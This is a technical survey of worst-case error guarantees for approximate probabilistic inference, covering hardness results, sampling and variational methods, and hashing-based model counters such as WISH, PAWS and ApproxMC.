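# Worst-case guarantees for decisions based on approximate probabilistic inference

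## Inference, decisions and the meanings of a worst-case guarantee

Probabilistic inference is the computation of a probability or an expected value from a given probabilistic model. An agent acting under uncertainty computes the answer to a query, such as how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road, and then uses it to choose an action, usually the one with the highest expected utility. Computing an exact answer often takes too long for models of realistic size, so most systems approximate. Most approximation methods return a number without any limit on its error. A worst-case guarantee is a limit on the error that holds for every model and query the algorithm accepts.

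Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford University, brought the question to AI safety in 2015. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists him among 37 teams that the institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, chose from nearly 300 applicants. Future of Life Institute's *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2023) describes his $250,000 project, which aimed to develop inference methods that scale and also come with "certificates" of accuracy, as in formal verification. He argued in the proposal that exact methods did not scale and that most approximate methods in common use had no formal guarantee. Ermon then spoke on the subject at a colloquium in Berkeley that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran together. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust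 and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* dates his talk to 1 June 2016, in a week on robustness and error tolerance. In his slides, *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*, he pointed to a double standard in which people who build logical reasoning engines insist on sound answers, while people who build probabilistic ones have cared more about scale. Confusing 0.01 with 0.96 is usually harmful, though an error in the sixth decimal may not be.

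### From a query to a sum

Ermon's talk uses a model with three yes/no variables for rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. It multiplies 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.99 to get the weight of the case in which all three are true. We can read 0.2 as the probability of rain, 0.01 as the probability that the sprinkler runs when it rains, and 0.99 as the probability of wet grass given both. To give every assignment of truth values a weight, we also assume that the sprinkler runs with probability 0.4 when there is no rain, and that the grass gets wet with probability 0.8 from rain alone, 0.9 from the sprinkler alone and 0 from neither.

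| Rain | Sprinkler | Weight with wet grass | Weight with dry grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00198 | 0.00002 |
| yes | off | 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.1584 | 0.0396 |
| no | on | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288 | 0.032 |
| no | off | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.48 |

The probability of wet grass is the sum of the wet column, 0.448. The probability of rain given wet grass is a ratio of two sums, (0.00198 + 0.1584) / 0.44838, or about 0.358. In general, if W(A) stands for the total weight of the assignments in which A holds, then

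Pr[A given E] = W(A and E) / W(E).

Computing W is weighted model counting. When every weight is 0 or 1, the model is a logical formula and W is the number of assignments that satisfy it. One of Ermon's examples is the formula (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃). Four of the eight assignments satisfy it, and x₁ is true in one of them, so x₁ has probability 1/4 if the four are equally likely.

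An expected utility is the same kind of sum, with each weight multiplied by the utility of that case. Suppose an agent sees wet grass, and it loses 1 unit of utility if it carries an umbrella and 4 if it gets caught in the rain without one. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 4 × 0.358 = 1.43 units, so the agent should carry it. If the inference step returned a rain probability of 0.2 instead, the agent would calculate an expected loss of only 0.8 and leave the umbrella behind. Its regret, the expected utility lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one, would be 1.43 − 1 = 0.43.

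### Why exact and approximate inference are hard

Three binary variables have eight possible assignments, but a thousand have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too many for any computer to list. Algorithms such as variable elimination avoid listing them all by exploiting conditional independence. These algorithms run fast when the network of dependencies is sparse, but can take exponential time when it is densely connected.

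Complexity theory explains why nobody has found a general way round this. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the input. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, is in NP. It is also NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The class #P contains the corresponding problems of counting solutions. Model counting is #P-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P, which most theorists believe is a much harder class than NP.

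Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard (recounted in Huggins 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). A Bayesian network is a directed graph with a probability table for each variable given its parents, and the rain model is a small example. The proof builds a logical formula into the network. Each of the formula's n variables is a fair coin, and further nodes compute the clauses and then the truth value of the whole formula. The probability that the last node is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so anyone who can compute it exactly can count the solutions.

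Multiplicative approximation is also hard for the same network. An estimate within any fixed factor of the true probability is zero exactly when that probability is zero, so computing it determines whether the formula has a solution.

Proving hardness for additive error takes one more step. Suppose the agent has observed that the last node is true, so only satisfying assignments have nonzero probability, and it can estimate the probability that x₁ is true with an error below 0.5. If x₁ is true in every satisfying assignment, the exact answer is 1 and the estimate must be above 0.5. If x₁ is false in every one, the estimate must be below 0.5. So if any satisfying assignment exists, at least one gives x₁ the value that the estimate favours. The procedure fixes x₁ at that value, repeats with x₂, and after n queries has found a satisfying assignment if one exists. Dagum and Luby showed in 1993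 that both kinds of approximation are NP-hard for deterministic algorithms. Huggins adds that a fast randomised algorithm would place NP inside RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly with errors only on "yes" instances. Dagum and Luby (1997) note in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that a single observed variable is enough for hardness.

Conditioning on observations makes a small additive error hard to guarantee. Without observations, a computer can simulate the network from causes to effects and count how often the event occurs. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) simulations bring the estimate within additive error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 38,000 simulations, however many variables the network has. But an agent nearly always conditions on what it has seen. If its observations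 had a prior probability of 10⁻¹², simulation reproduces them about once in a trillion runs.

Restricting the formulas to simple kinds does not help much either. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Roth (1993; journal version 1996) showed that counting solutions is intractable even for Horn formulas, which consist of plain if-then rules, and for monotone formulas, which contain no negation. Finding one solution is easy in both cases. For most of these restricted classes, even approximate counting is intractable. Monotone formulas made of clauses "x or y" are an example. A solution never makes both variables of a clause false, and finding the largest set of variables that can all be false together is NP-hard. If we replace each variable by r copies, and each clause "x or y" by clauses pairing every copy of x with every copy of y, then each set of k original variables that can be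 false together accounts for (2ʳ − 1)ᵏ solutions. For large r, the largest sets account for most of the solutions, so a rough count is enough to determine their size.

Approximate counting is still easier than exact counting. Huggins overstates Roth's theorem by describing it as making multiplicative approximation #P-complete. Ermon's main theorem shows that a sum over 2ⁿ assignments can be approximated to any desired multiplicative accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, using about n log n calls to an NP oracle, an idealised solver that answers any satisfiability question correctly. The algorithm adds random parity constraints to the model. Real solvers fall short of the oracle, but by Ermon's figures the problems they can handle grew from about 100 variables in the early 1990s to a million some 25 years later.

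A decision often depends only on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the probability of a crash exceeds 0.01, but inference is still hard in this form. Kwisthout (2007) describes this version as PP-complete, where PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all candidate solutions work.

All of these results concern the worst network. Dagum and Luby also found a large class of easier networks, those without extreme probabilities. Each value of each variable has a ratio between its highest and lowest conditional probabilities, over all settings of the parents. If the largest such ratio stays within a polynomial in the size of the network, a randomised algorithm can achieve a multiplicative guarantee in polynomial time, at least when the number of observations is small and fixed. The algorithm weights each simulated case by how well it fits the observations,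 and the bounded ratio stops a few rare cases from dominating the total. In the rain model, the sprinkler's ratio is 0.4/0.01 = 40, which is harmless, but the ratio for wet grass is 0.99/0, and that single zero means the model fails the condition. If the zero were 0.01, the largest ratio would be 99. Models with strict rules, where one thing always or never follows from another, have many such zeros.

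### What depends on P versus NP, and what changed in 2026

The reductions above hold whether or not P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, equals NP. But they rule out a fast deterministic algorithm only if P ≠ NP, and a fast randomised one only under the somewhat stronger assumption that NP is not contained in RP. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could replace the NP oracle, and guaranteed approximate inference would become tractable in principle, though exact counting might stay hard.

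P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem and reports no solution for P versus NP. In late November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% (Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after one result that AI systems found that autumn and raised it by a point after another, and both results bear on inference.

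The earlier result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic subexponential algorithm that counts the solutions, which is the inference task itself. OpenAI announced its own counting algorithm at almost the same time. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including one for inference in densely connected networks, have lost their premise. The NP-hardness results stand, because a subexponential bound is weaker than a polynomial one. No one can yet use the speed-up. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that even the better version of its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer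 could store a larger input.

In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is found by multiplying together one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and adding up the products over all such choices. By Aaronson's account, a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n × n table must grow faster than any polynomial in n. The permanent is a weighted model count, so an exact method that compiles each model into a circuit of sums and products, valid for any weights, cannot keep that circuit small for every model. This conclusion needs no assumption about P and NP. An ordinary program has more freedom because it can exploit the particular bits it receives, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains. The proof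 therefore does not settle P versus NP or rule out a fast inference algorithm of some other design.

### Kinds of guarantee

No known method is fast and exact on every model, so in practice it matters what an approximate method guarantees. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* sorts methods into those with guaranteed bounds, those with probabilistic bounds (such as within 0.1 of the right answer 95% of the time) and best-effort methods. The table divides them more finely, which helps with decisions. In it, p is the true probability.

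| Guarantee | What the user gets | What it holds over | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic interval | Numbers l and u with l ≤ p ≤ u | Every input and every run | The interval may be as wide as 0 to 1 |
| (ε, δ) | An estimate within error ε, except with probability at most δ | Every input; δ refers to the algorithm's own random choices | A bad run looks like a good one |
| One-sided | A value that p cannot exceed, or cannot fall below | Every input, sometimes except with probability δ | The distance on the other side |
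| Asymptotic | Estimates that converge to p | Every input, as computing time goes to infinity | The error at any finite time |
| Average | A small mean error | Queries drawn from a stated distribution | The error on any particular query |

These guarantees may bound additive or multiplicative error, and the choice matters a great deal for rare events. If p is one in a million, an additive guarantee with ε = 0.01 allows an estimate of 0 or of 0.009, which is 9,000 times too high. A multiplicative guarantee with factor 2 keeps the estimate between 0.5 and 2 in a million. If the event is a fatal collision, only the multiplicative guarantee is informative.

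A relative-error guarantee also requires more computation. By a standard Chernoff bound, plain simulation needs about 3 ln(2/δ)/(pε²) runs to come within a factor 1 ± ε of p. With p at one in a million, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, that is 2.3 billion runs. The formula depends on p, which is unknown, so the user cannot tell in advance how many runs are needed. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, pointed out that it is NP-hard even to determine whether the required number is finite, since it is finite only if p is above zero.

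Average guarantees typically come from testing. A developer trains a neural network to return inference results, checks it on held-out queries and finds a mean error of 0.009. A network that is off by 0.9 on one query in a hundred and perfect on the rest would have the same mean error. The mean implies that at most 9% of queries from the same distribution can have an error above 0.1, but it doesn't show which ones, and this bound no longer applies once the agent meets a different mix of situations.

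### Why sampling and variational methods rarely give a usable bound

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods take a random walk through the assignments. The rules for each move ensure that, in the long run, the walk visits every assignment in proportion to its weight. Turning this asymptotic guarantee into an (ε, δ) guarantee requires a bound, unknown for most models, on the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the walk's position closely follows the target distribution from any starting point.

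If the assignments fall into two clusters of equal total weight and the walk has a 10⁻⁹ chance per step of crossing between them, then after a million steps the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it has never left the cluster where it began. In that case the running averages look stable. But an event that occurs in every assignment in the other cluster and in no others has an estimated probability of 0, although its true probability is 0.5.

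Unless NP is contained in RP, Dagum and Luby's hardness theorem implies that a random walk must mix slowly on some networks, because a walk that mixed fast on every network would provide the approximation that the theorem rules out. Mathematicians have proved fast mixing for a growing number of problem families. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes work on rapid mixing for random rewiring of graphs and on approximate counting of perfect matchings and contingency tables. Each proof applies only to a particular family, and a self-driving car's model of a junction is unlikely to belong to one.

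Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation, searching a fixed family of simple distributions for the member closest to the target. The simplest version, mean field, treats all variables as independent. Ermon objects that even the closest member can be arbitrarily far from the target. For example, suppose two components fail together with probability 0.5 and otherwise both work. The usual measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the target, is infinite for any approximation that lets one fail without the other. The only independent distributions that avoid this are the one in which both components certainly fail and the one in which both certainly work. These are equally close to the target, so an optimiser may return the second, which gives probability 0 to a failure that happens half the time. With m separate pairs of this kind, the distance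 is m ln 2, which grows without limit as m increases.

The optimisation guarantees a lower bound on the total weight W. But a conditional probability is a ratio of two such totals, and lower bounds on both the numerator and the denominator put no useful limit on the ratio.

### The worst input and the worst outcome

"Worst case" in these guarantees refers to the inputs of an algorithm. An (ε, δ) guarantee holds for every model and query, including the hardest, but it does not limit how bad the outcome of a decision can be. Suppose a self-driving car computes the exact probability of a crash on a trip, 0.001, and takes the trip because the benefit outweighs the risk. It has made no inference error, but over 10,000 such trips it will still crash about ten times. Conversely, a planner that prepares for the worst possible outcome of every action needs no probabilities, but it may never choose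 to drive.

δ needs similar care when an agent makes many queries. With δ = 0.001 and 10,000 queries, up to ten estimates on average may fall outside the error band. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁷ keeps the chance of any failure to at most 0.001. Simulation methods that need a number of runs proportional to ln(2/δ) would then need only about 2.2 times as many.

Ermon's grant summary does not separate the two meanings. It says that existing methods lack worst-case guarantees on the quality of their results, and gives the example that nobody can rule out catastrophic failures. A certificate of accuracy would rule out failures caused by a miscalculated probability, such as treating a 0.1 chance that another car cuts in as 0.01. Future of Life Institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* reports that Ermon's team planned to spend its second year on the step from probabilities to decisions. The article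 also gives an example of a limit that no inference algorithm removes. If the model leaves out the black ice on the road ahead, good reasoning cannot make the decision safe, because even a correctly certified probability is calculated for a road without ice.

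## Estimating probabilities by counting with random parity constraints

A satisfiability solver can find one solution of a formula, but inference requires the number of solutions or their total weight. Adding random parity constraints to the formula lets a solver estimate the number of solutions. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions, so the number of constraints that can be added before no solutions remain is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the original count.

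Ermon compares counting with random parity constraints to estimating the number of people in a hall. Everyone raises a hand and tosses a coin. Those who get tails lower their hands, and the others toss again. If the last hand goes down after about ten rounds, the hall holds about 2¹⁰ people. The approach goes back to Stockmeyer's 1983 work on approximate counting and to Valiant and Vazirani, who in 1986 used random constraints to reduce a formula's solutions to one. It became practical when solvers became fast enough to replace the NP oracle.

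### What one constraint does

To build a random parity constraint, the algorithm includes each variable with probability 1/2, then tosses a coin to decide whether the sum of the included variables must be odd or even. The three-variable formula from Ermon's talk has four solutions: 000, 010, 011 and 101. The constraint "x₂ + x₃ is odd" keeps 010 and 101, while "x₁ + x₃ is odd" keeps only 011. The 16 possible constraints keep an average of exactly two solutions.

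Any given assignment satisfies a random constraint with probability 1/2, because the last coin is fair whichever variables are in the sum. For two different assignments, the outcomes are also independent. The assignments disagree on at least one variable, and including that variable in the sum changes the parity of one but not the other, so their parities match with probability 1/2. Together with the fair last coin, this gives each of the four combined outcomes probability 1/4.

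This property is pairwise independence. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also proves independence for any three assignments. Independence fails for some sets of four. For example, the parities of 000, 010 and 001 determine the parity of 011. Solutions that come in such blocks tend to be kept or removed together, so the estimate from a single unlucky draw can be far off, and the analysis has to rely on the variance alone.

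### The bound on a single estimate

Suppose a formula has M solutions and the algorithm adds m independent constraints. Each solution survives with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the number of survivors X has mean μ = M/2ᵐ. Pairwise independence lets us add up the variances of the individual solutions, which gives μ(1 − 1/2ᵐ), a little less than μ. Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity misses its mean by a or more with probability at most its variance divided by a². Setting a = βμ gives

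Pr[|X − μ| ≥ βμ] ≤ 1/(β²μ).

The estimate of M is X × 2ᵐ, and it has the same relative error as X.

With 1,000 solutions and 5 constraints, 31.25 solutions survive on average. The chance that the number of survivors differs from this average by more than half is at most 1/(0.25 × 31.25) = 0.128. The estimate therefore lies between 500 and 1,500 with probability at least 0.872. If the algorithm repeats this 15 times with fresh constraints and takes the median, the median falls outside that range only if at least 8 of the 15 runs do, which has a probability of about 0.0002.

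Repeating the algorithm makes failure less likely but does not narrow the range. To get within 10% at the same 0.128 risk per run, an average of about 780 solutions must satisfy the random constraints, so the algorithm must use fewer constraints and the solver must list more solutions.

The bound does not depend on the number of variables or on how rare the solutions are. If the 1,000 solutions are among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments, plain simulation would almost never find one, but the chance that the parity-constraint estimate is off by more than half is still at most 0.128. The method therefore gives a multiplicative guarantee even for rare events. The hard part is now the solver's search for solutions that satisfy the parity constraints.

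### A threshold test

The user does not know M, and so does not know how many constraints to add. One way round this is to ask only whether any solution survives l constraints. Li, Jiang and Xue (2026), in *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization*, who use the test inside a search over decisions, state its accuracy in terms of a slack l* of at least 2:

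- If M is at least 2^(l + l*), some solution survives with probability at least 1 − 2^l*/(2^l* − 1)².
- If M is at most 2^(l − l*), no solution survives with at least the same probability.

Both parts follow from Chebyshev's inequality. In the first case, μ is at least 2^l*. If no solution survives, X falls short of its mean by more than μ − 1, which has probability at most μ/(μ − 1)². This bound shrinks as μ grows, so it is largest at μ = 2^l*. In the second case, μ is at most 2^(−l*). If any solution survives, X exceeds its mean by at least 1 − μ, which has probability at most μ/(1 − μ)². This bound is largest at μ = 2^(−l*), where it equals the largest value in the first case.

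A single test succeeds with probability at least 5/9 at l* = 2 and at least 41/49, or about 0.84, at l* = 3. A slightly more careful argument improves these bounds. An empty result differs from the mean by μ, so its probability is at most 1/μ, and the probability of at least one survivor is at most the expected number of survivors. Both error probabilities are therefore at most 2^(−l*), which raises the guaranteed success probability at l* = 2 to 3/4.

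A majority vote over repeated tests makes the answer reliable. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,120 tests are enough to bring the failure probability down to 0.001 if each succeeds with probability 5/9, and 56 are enough if each succeeds with probability 3/4. With l* = 3 and the 41/49 bound, 31 are enough. But more slack widens the grey zone, where either answer may come back, from a factor of 16 in M at l* = 2 to a factor of 64 at l* = 3.

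The algorithm estimates the count by raising l, the number of parity constraints, until most of the repeated tests find no solution that satisfies all of them. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues, 2015) describes a version whose estimate is within a factor of 16 of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ.

A factor of 16 is too coarse for most decisions, but a general method can shrink it. If we join k copies of the formula, each with its own variables, the joint formula has Mᵏ solutions. If we estimate Mᵏ within a factor of 16 and take the k-th root, we get an estimate of M within a factor of 16^(1/k). Getting within 10% requires 30 copies, so a formula with 100 variables becomes one with 3,000.

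### ApproxMC

ApproxMC avoids the copies by counting the survivors instead of only checking whether any exist. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi introduced it in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). Later versions of the algorithm work as follows.

1. It computes a limit from the tolerance ε, 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)². The limit is about 72 for ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 for ε = 0.1.
2. It asks the solver for solutions of the original formula until the solver runs out or reaches the limit. If the solver runs out, the count is exact and the algorithm stops.
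3. It draws a sequence of random constraints and finds the smallest number m of them that leaves fewer solutions than the limit.
4. It multiplies the number of survivors by 2ᵐ.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with fresh constraints and returns the median.

Adding a constraint can only remove solutions, so the search for m can skip values at first and then narrow the range. The number of solver calls grows with log n, where n is the number of variables, and with 1/ε² and log(1/δ).

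The Chebyshev bound above assumes a fixed m, but step 3 chooses m based on the survivors. The proof therefore lists the ways a round can fail. The search may stop at least three constraints too early, with probability at most 1/62.5. Or the number of survivors may be misleading at one of the next three values of m, with probabilities of at most 1/20.68, 1/10.84 and 1/4.92. Together, these bounds mean a round fails with probability at most 0.36, so the median of nine rounds fails with probability below 0.2.

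Most published tests use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which allow up to a one-in-five chance that the count is off by more than a factor of 1.8. Lowering δ to 0.001 requires more than 100 rounds by the same calculation. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the guarantee allows. In an example from Tan and colleagues, their tool returned 184 for a formula with ten variables and 180 solutions.

The errors grow when an agent divides two sums to get a conditional probability. If each sum is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, the ratio is within a factor of (1 + ε)², and the chance that this bound fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. In the rain model, where the true probability of rain given wet grass is 0.358, ε = 0.1 guarantees an answer between 0.296 and 0.433. With ε = 0.8, the answer could be anything from 0.11 to 1.

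### Weighted sums and samples

Most probabilistic models have unequal weights, and a few heavy assignments may make up most of the total. A randomly chosen subset of assignments will probably miss them. Meel's talk *Approximating Probabilistic Inference without Losing Guarantees* defines the tilt as the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest nonzero one. In the rain model it is 0.48/0.00002 = 24,000. WeightMC, his weighted relative of ApproxMC, needs a number of solver calls proportional to the tilt. Sorting the assignments into bands whose weights differ by at most a factor of 2 can reduce this to the logarithm of the tilt, and the rain model needs 15 such bands. But the solver must then handle limits on the weight together with parity constraints, and no solver did both well when Meel gave the talk.

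Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2013), in *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*, replaced the satisfiability question with an optimisation. Their algorithm, WISH, adds i parity constraints and asks for the heaviest assignment that survives. Imagine all 2ⁿ assignments sorted by weight, and let bᵢ be the weight of the one in position 2ⁱ. About one of the 2ⁱ heaviest assignments should survive i constraints, so the heaviest survivor should weigh about as much as bᵢ. WISH repeats this for every i from 0 to n, takes the median at each level, and combines the medians as estimates of the bᵢ:

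W ≈ b₀ + b₁ + 2b₂ + 4b₃ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹bₙ.

The rain model has eight assignments, and the weights in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 0.48, 0.288, 0.0396 and 0. The formula gives 0.48 + 0.288 + 0.0792 + 0 = 0.847, and the true total is 1. With exact values of bᵢ, the true total always lies between the result and twice the result. WISH has only medians in place of the exact values, and by the slack-2 argument each median lies between the weights two levels up and two levels down. This widens the guarantee to a factor of 16, but joining copies of the model can tighten it again.

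WISH is the algorithm behind Ermon's theorem on n log n solver calls, and the theorem's constant is large. For n = 60 and δ = 0.01, WISH requires about 4,500 repeats at each level, or about 270,000 optimisations in total. These are independent, so they can run in parallel. According to *Towards Efficient Discrete Integration via Adaptive Quantile Queries* (2019), a later variant, AdaWISH, obtains the same guarantee with far fewer optimisations by choosing its levels adaptively.

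WISH is weaker at estimating ratios, because two sums that are each within a factor of 16 give a conditional probability within a factor of 256. An alternative is to draw samples from the distribution and estimate any probability from them. *Embed and Project* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013) does this with an algorithm called PAWS, which works in three stages.

First, PAWS rounds the weights to a geometric scale, where neighbouring values differ by a factor r, and drops the lightest assignments, whose total probability is at most ε. Second, it adds extra variables so that an assignment r times heavier than another appears in r times as many combinations. Sampling uniformly from the combinations is then the same as sampling from the rounded distribution. Third, it adds parity constraints until only a few combinations remain, lists them, and picks one at random. It sometimes returns nothing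 and has to start again.

PAWS samples each assignment it keeps with a probability within a constant factor of the correct one. Rounding contributes a factor of about r², which is 4 with one extra variable per step of the scale, 1.78 with two and 1.31 with three, but a finer scale gives the solver a larger space to search. The parity constraints contribute the rest, which a user can also reduce by accepting more failed attempts. Unlike the guarantee for a random walk, this one holds after a finite, known amount of work, provided the solver finishes.

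### Early tests

The 2013 tests used Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each variable takes one of two values, and each interaction favours either equal or opposite values. Strong interactions create separate clusters of likely assignments, and random walks get stuck in one cluster.

Ermon and colleagues ran WISH on models with 10 to 60 variables in which every pair interacts. Brute force could compute the true answer only up to 25 variables, and over that range the WISH estimates were visually indistinguishable from it. The usual variational methods began to diverge at about that size. At 60 variables, the solver finished every optimisation within eight hours on a cluster with 642 cores. The other methods' answers at that size lay well outside the interval that WISH guarantees.

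The same paper includes a test in which the approximation affects a choice between models. The researchers trained three neural networks on handwritten digits and ranked them by the probability each assigned to the data, which requires a sum over all states of the network. Mean field ranked the three in the opposite order from WISH. The networks that WISH ranked higher produced samples that looked more like real digits. However, the true sums were unknown, and some of the optimisations did not finish.

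PAWS was tested on 8 × 8 Ising grids and software verification problems. On the grids, each method was given ten minutes. Gibbs sampling, a standard random walk, took about 100 million steps and still gave clearly wrong probabilities, while PAWS came close to the true ones. The verification problems came from a Microsoft tool that generates test inputs for programs, and each had hundreds of variables. On these, Gibbs sampling often found no valid program trace, or found one and never moved to another. PAWS took between 35 seconds and half an hour to produce 1,000 samples.

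### Long and short constraints

A standard random constraint involves about half of all the variables, which slows the solver. Solvers fix some variables and deduce others, but they can deduce nothing from a constraint on k variables until k − 1 of them are fixed. Writing such a constraint in ordinary clauses takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses. Gaussian elimination quickly solves any number of parity constraints on their own, but solving them together with the original formula is hard. In the tests by Ermon and colleagues, the slowest optimisations had about n/2 constraints.

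Shorter constraints are easier for the solver. Each one still keeps half of the solutions on average, but solutions that differ in only a few variables are likely to be kept or removed together. Zhao and colleagues worked out how short the constraints can be. When the number of constraints m is proportional to n, the hardest case in practice, a length proportional to log n is both sufficient and necessary for large n.

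An example shows why constraints must have a minimum length. Suppose that about m variables are free and all the others are fixed at 0. If a constraint includes each variable with probability f, it misses all the free variables with probability of about e^(−fm). At f = (ln m)/m this equals 1/m, so on average one of the m constraints contains no free variable. That constraint either keeps every solution or removes every solution, so its result gives no information about how many there are. With 1,000 variables and 500 constraints, this threshold corresponds to an average length of about 12 variables. The formula that Zhao and colleagues prove sufficient gives about 60, and standard constraints have about 500, although both formulas hold only for large enough n.

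With fewer constraints, the required length goes up. If m grows only as n^β with β below 1, a length of about n^(1−β) log² n is proven to be sufficient, and for a fixed small number of constraints the sufficient length returns to n/2.

Other researchers shortened constraints by using more information about the formula:

- Meel applies the constraints only to an independent support, a set of variables whose values determine all the others. If a formula defines c as "a or b", the constraints can leave out c. Translating a problem into clauses often multiplies the number of variables by a hundred or more, so the saving can be large.
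- Meel and Akshay (2020), in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, designed sparse constraints that keep the (ε, δ) guarantee and showed that they reduce the running time.
- Solutions that differ from each other in many variables need shorter constraints. *Approximate Model Counting, Sparse XOR Constraints and Minimum Distance* (2019) calculates the length from a known minimum distance.
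- Thornton (2026), in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*, first samples a few solutions and avoids any parity on which they all agree, since it would probably keep or remove everything at once. The variance never exceeds that of standard constraints, so the guarantee holds, and single estimates missed the true count less often in his tests.

Other kinds of constraints can also be faster. Ermon tried "tribes" constraints, which hold when at least one of several small groups of conditions is fully true. On eight test problems, the solver took 1 to 51 seconds with tribes constraints and 74 to 829 seconds with parity constraints, and the lower bounds were similarly good in most cases. Parity constraints still give the most accurate counts for a given number of constraints.

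### When the solver runs out of time

All the guarantees so far assume that the solver answers every question correctly. If it finds a solution, anyone can confirm the answer by checking that solution. The solver usually runs out of time when it is trying to prove that no solution exists, because it must rule out the entire search space.

If the counter treats a time-out as "no solution found", it still gives a lower bound on the number of solutions, M. The chance that some solution survives m constraints cannot exceed the expected number of survivors, M/2ᵐ, so M is at least 2ᵐ times that chance. Zhao and colleagues point out that the lower bound holds for constraints of any length. They also derive an upper bound for any length, but that bound requires the solver to confirm that some of the constrained formulas have no solution.

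Ermon and colleagues counted valid Sudoku grids this way. After fixing one block of the grid, they found a solution in 60% of runs with 52 constraints and in 45% of runs with 53. The second figure gives 0.45 × 2⁵³ solutions, and multiplying by the 9! ways to fill the fixed block gives 1.5 × 10²¹ grids. The true number is 6.67 × 10²¹. Because the 45% is an estimate, a rigorous lower bound has to be somewhat below 1.5 × 10²¹. By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, about 230 runs would justify a lower bound of two thirds of this value, with a failure probability of 0.001. On a relaxed version of the puzzle, mean field estimated the number of solutions at e⁻²³⁸, which is practically zero.

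WISH behaves similarly. If the optimiser misses the heaviest assignment, the output can only decrease, and the true sum is still at least one sixteenth of the output with probability 1 − δ. This lower bound rises as the optimiser runs, so a user can stop at any time. If every returned weight is within a factor L of the best one, the output is within a factor of 16L of the true sum. Many optimisers also report an upper limit on the best possible weight, and using these limits in the formula gives an approximate upper bound on the sum.

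Even a variational method can serve as the optimiser. Ermon reports that mean field yields tight bounds if it runs after random parity constraints have reduced the set of assignments. The family of independent distributions includes distributions that put all their probability on one assignment, so the best member is at least as good as the heaviest remaining assignment. However, mean field may stop at a local optimum, in which case only the lower bound is certain.

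Whether the upper or lower bound still holds after a time-out matters for the decision. A lower bound on the probability of a crash can show that an action is too dangerous, but not that it is safe. If the agent conditions on observations, it also needs an upper bound on W(E), as with the lower bounds from variational methods.

### Current counters and mixed domains

The sixth version of ApproxMC raises very small survivor counts to a fixed minimum, which makes underestimates rarer and so reduces the number of rounds. Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, noticed that ApproxMC's developers had chosen the constants, such as the 9.84 above, to simplify the proof. They searched for the fastest constants that keep the guarantee and made the program 1.65 to 2.46 times faster. The seventh version works only for ε above 1.

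Other programs count solutions of richer formulas. *CSB* (2026) presents a counter for bit-vectors, the fixed-width integers that software uses. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) introduces pact, which accepts formulas that mix discrete variables with real or floating-point numbers. The three groups of rows in the table use different benchmarks, so success rates are comparable only within a group.

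| Counter | Type of formula | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxMC, in the tests by Tan and colleagues | True/false variables | 1,211 of 1,896 |
| The same with the newer rounding and an independent support | True/false variables | 1,787 of 1,896 |
| SMTApproxMC, the earlier leading approximate counter | Bit-vectors | 111 of 661 |
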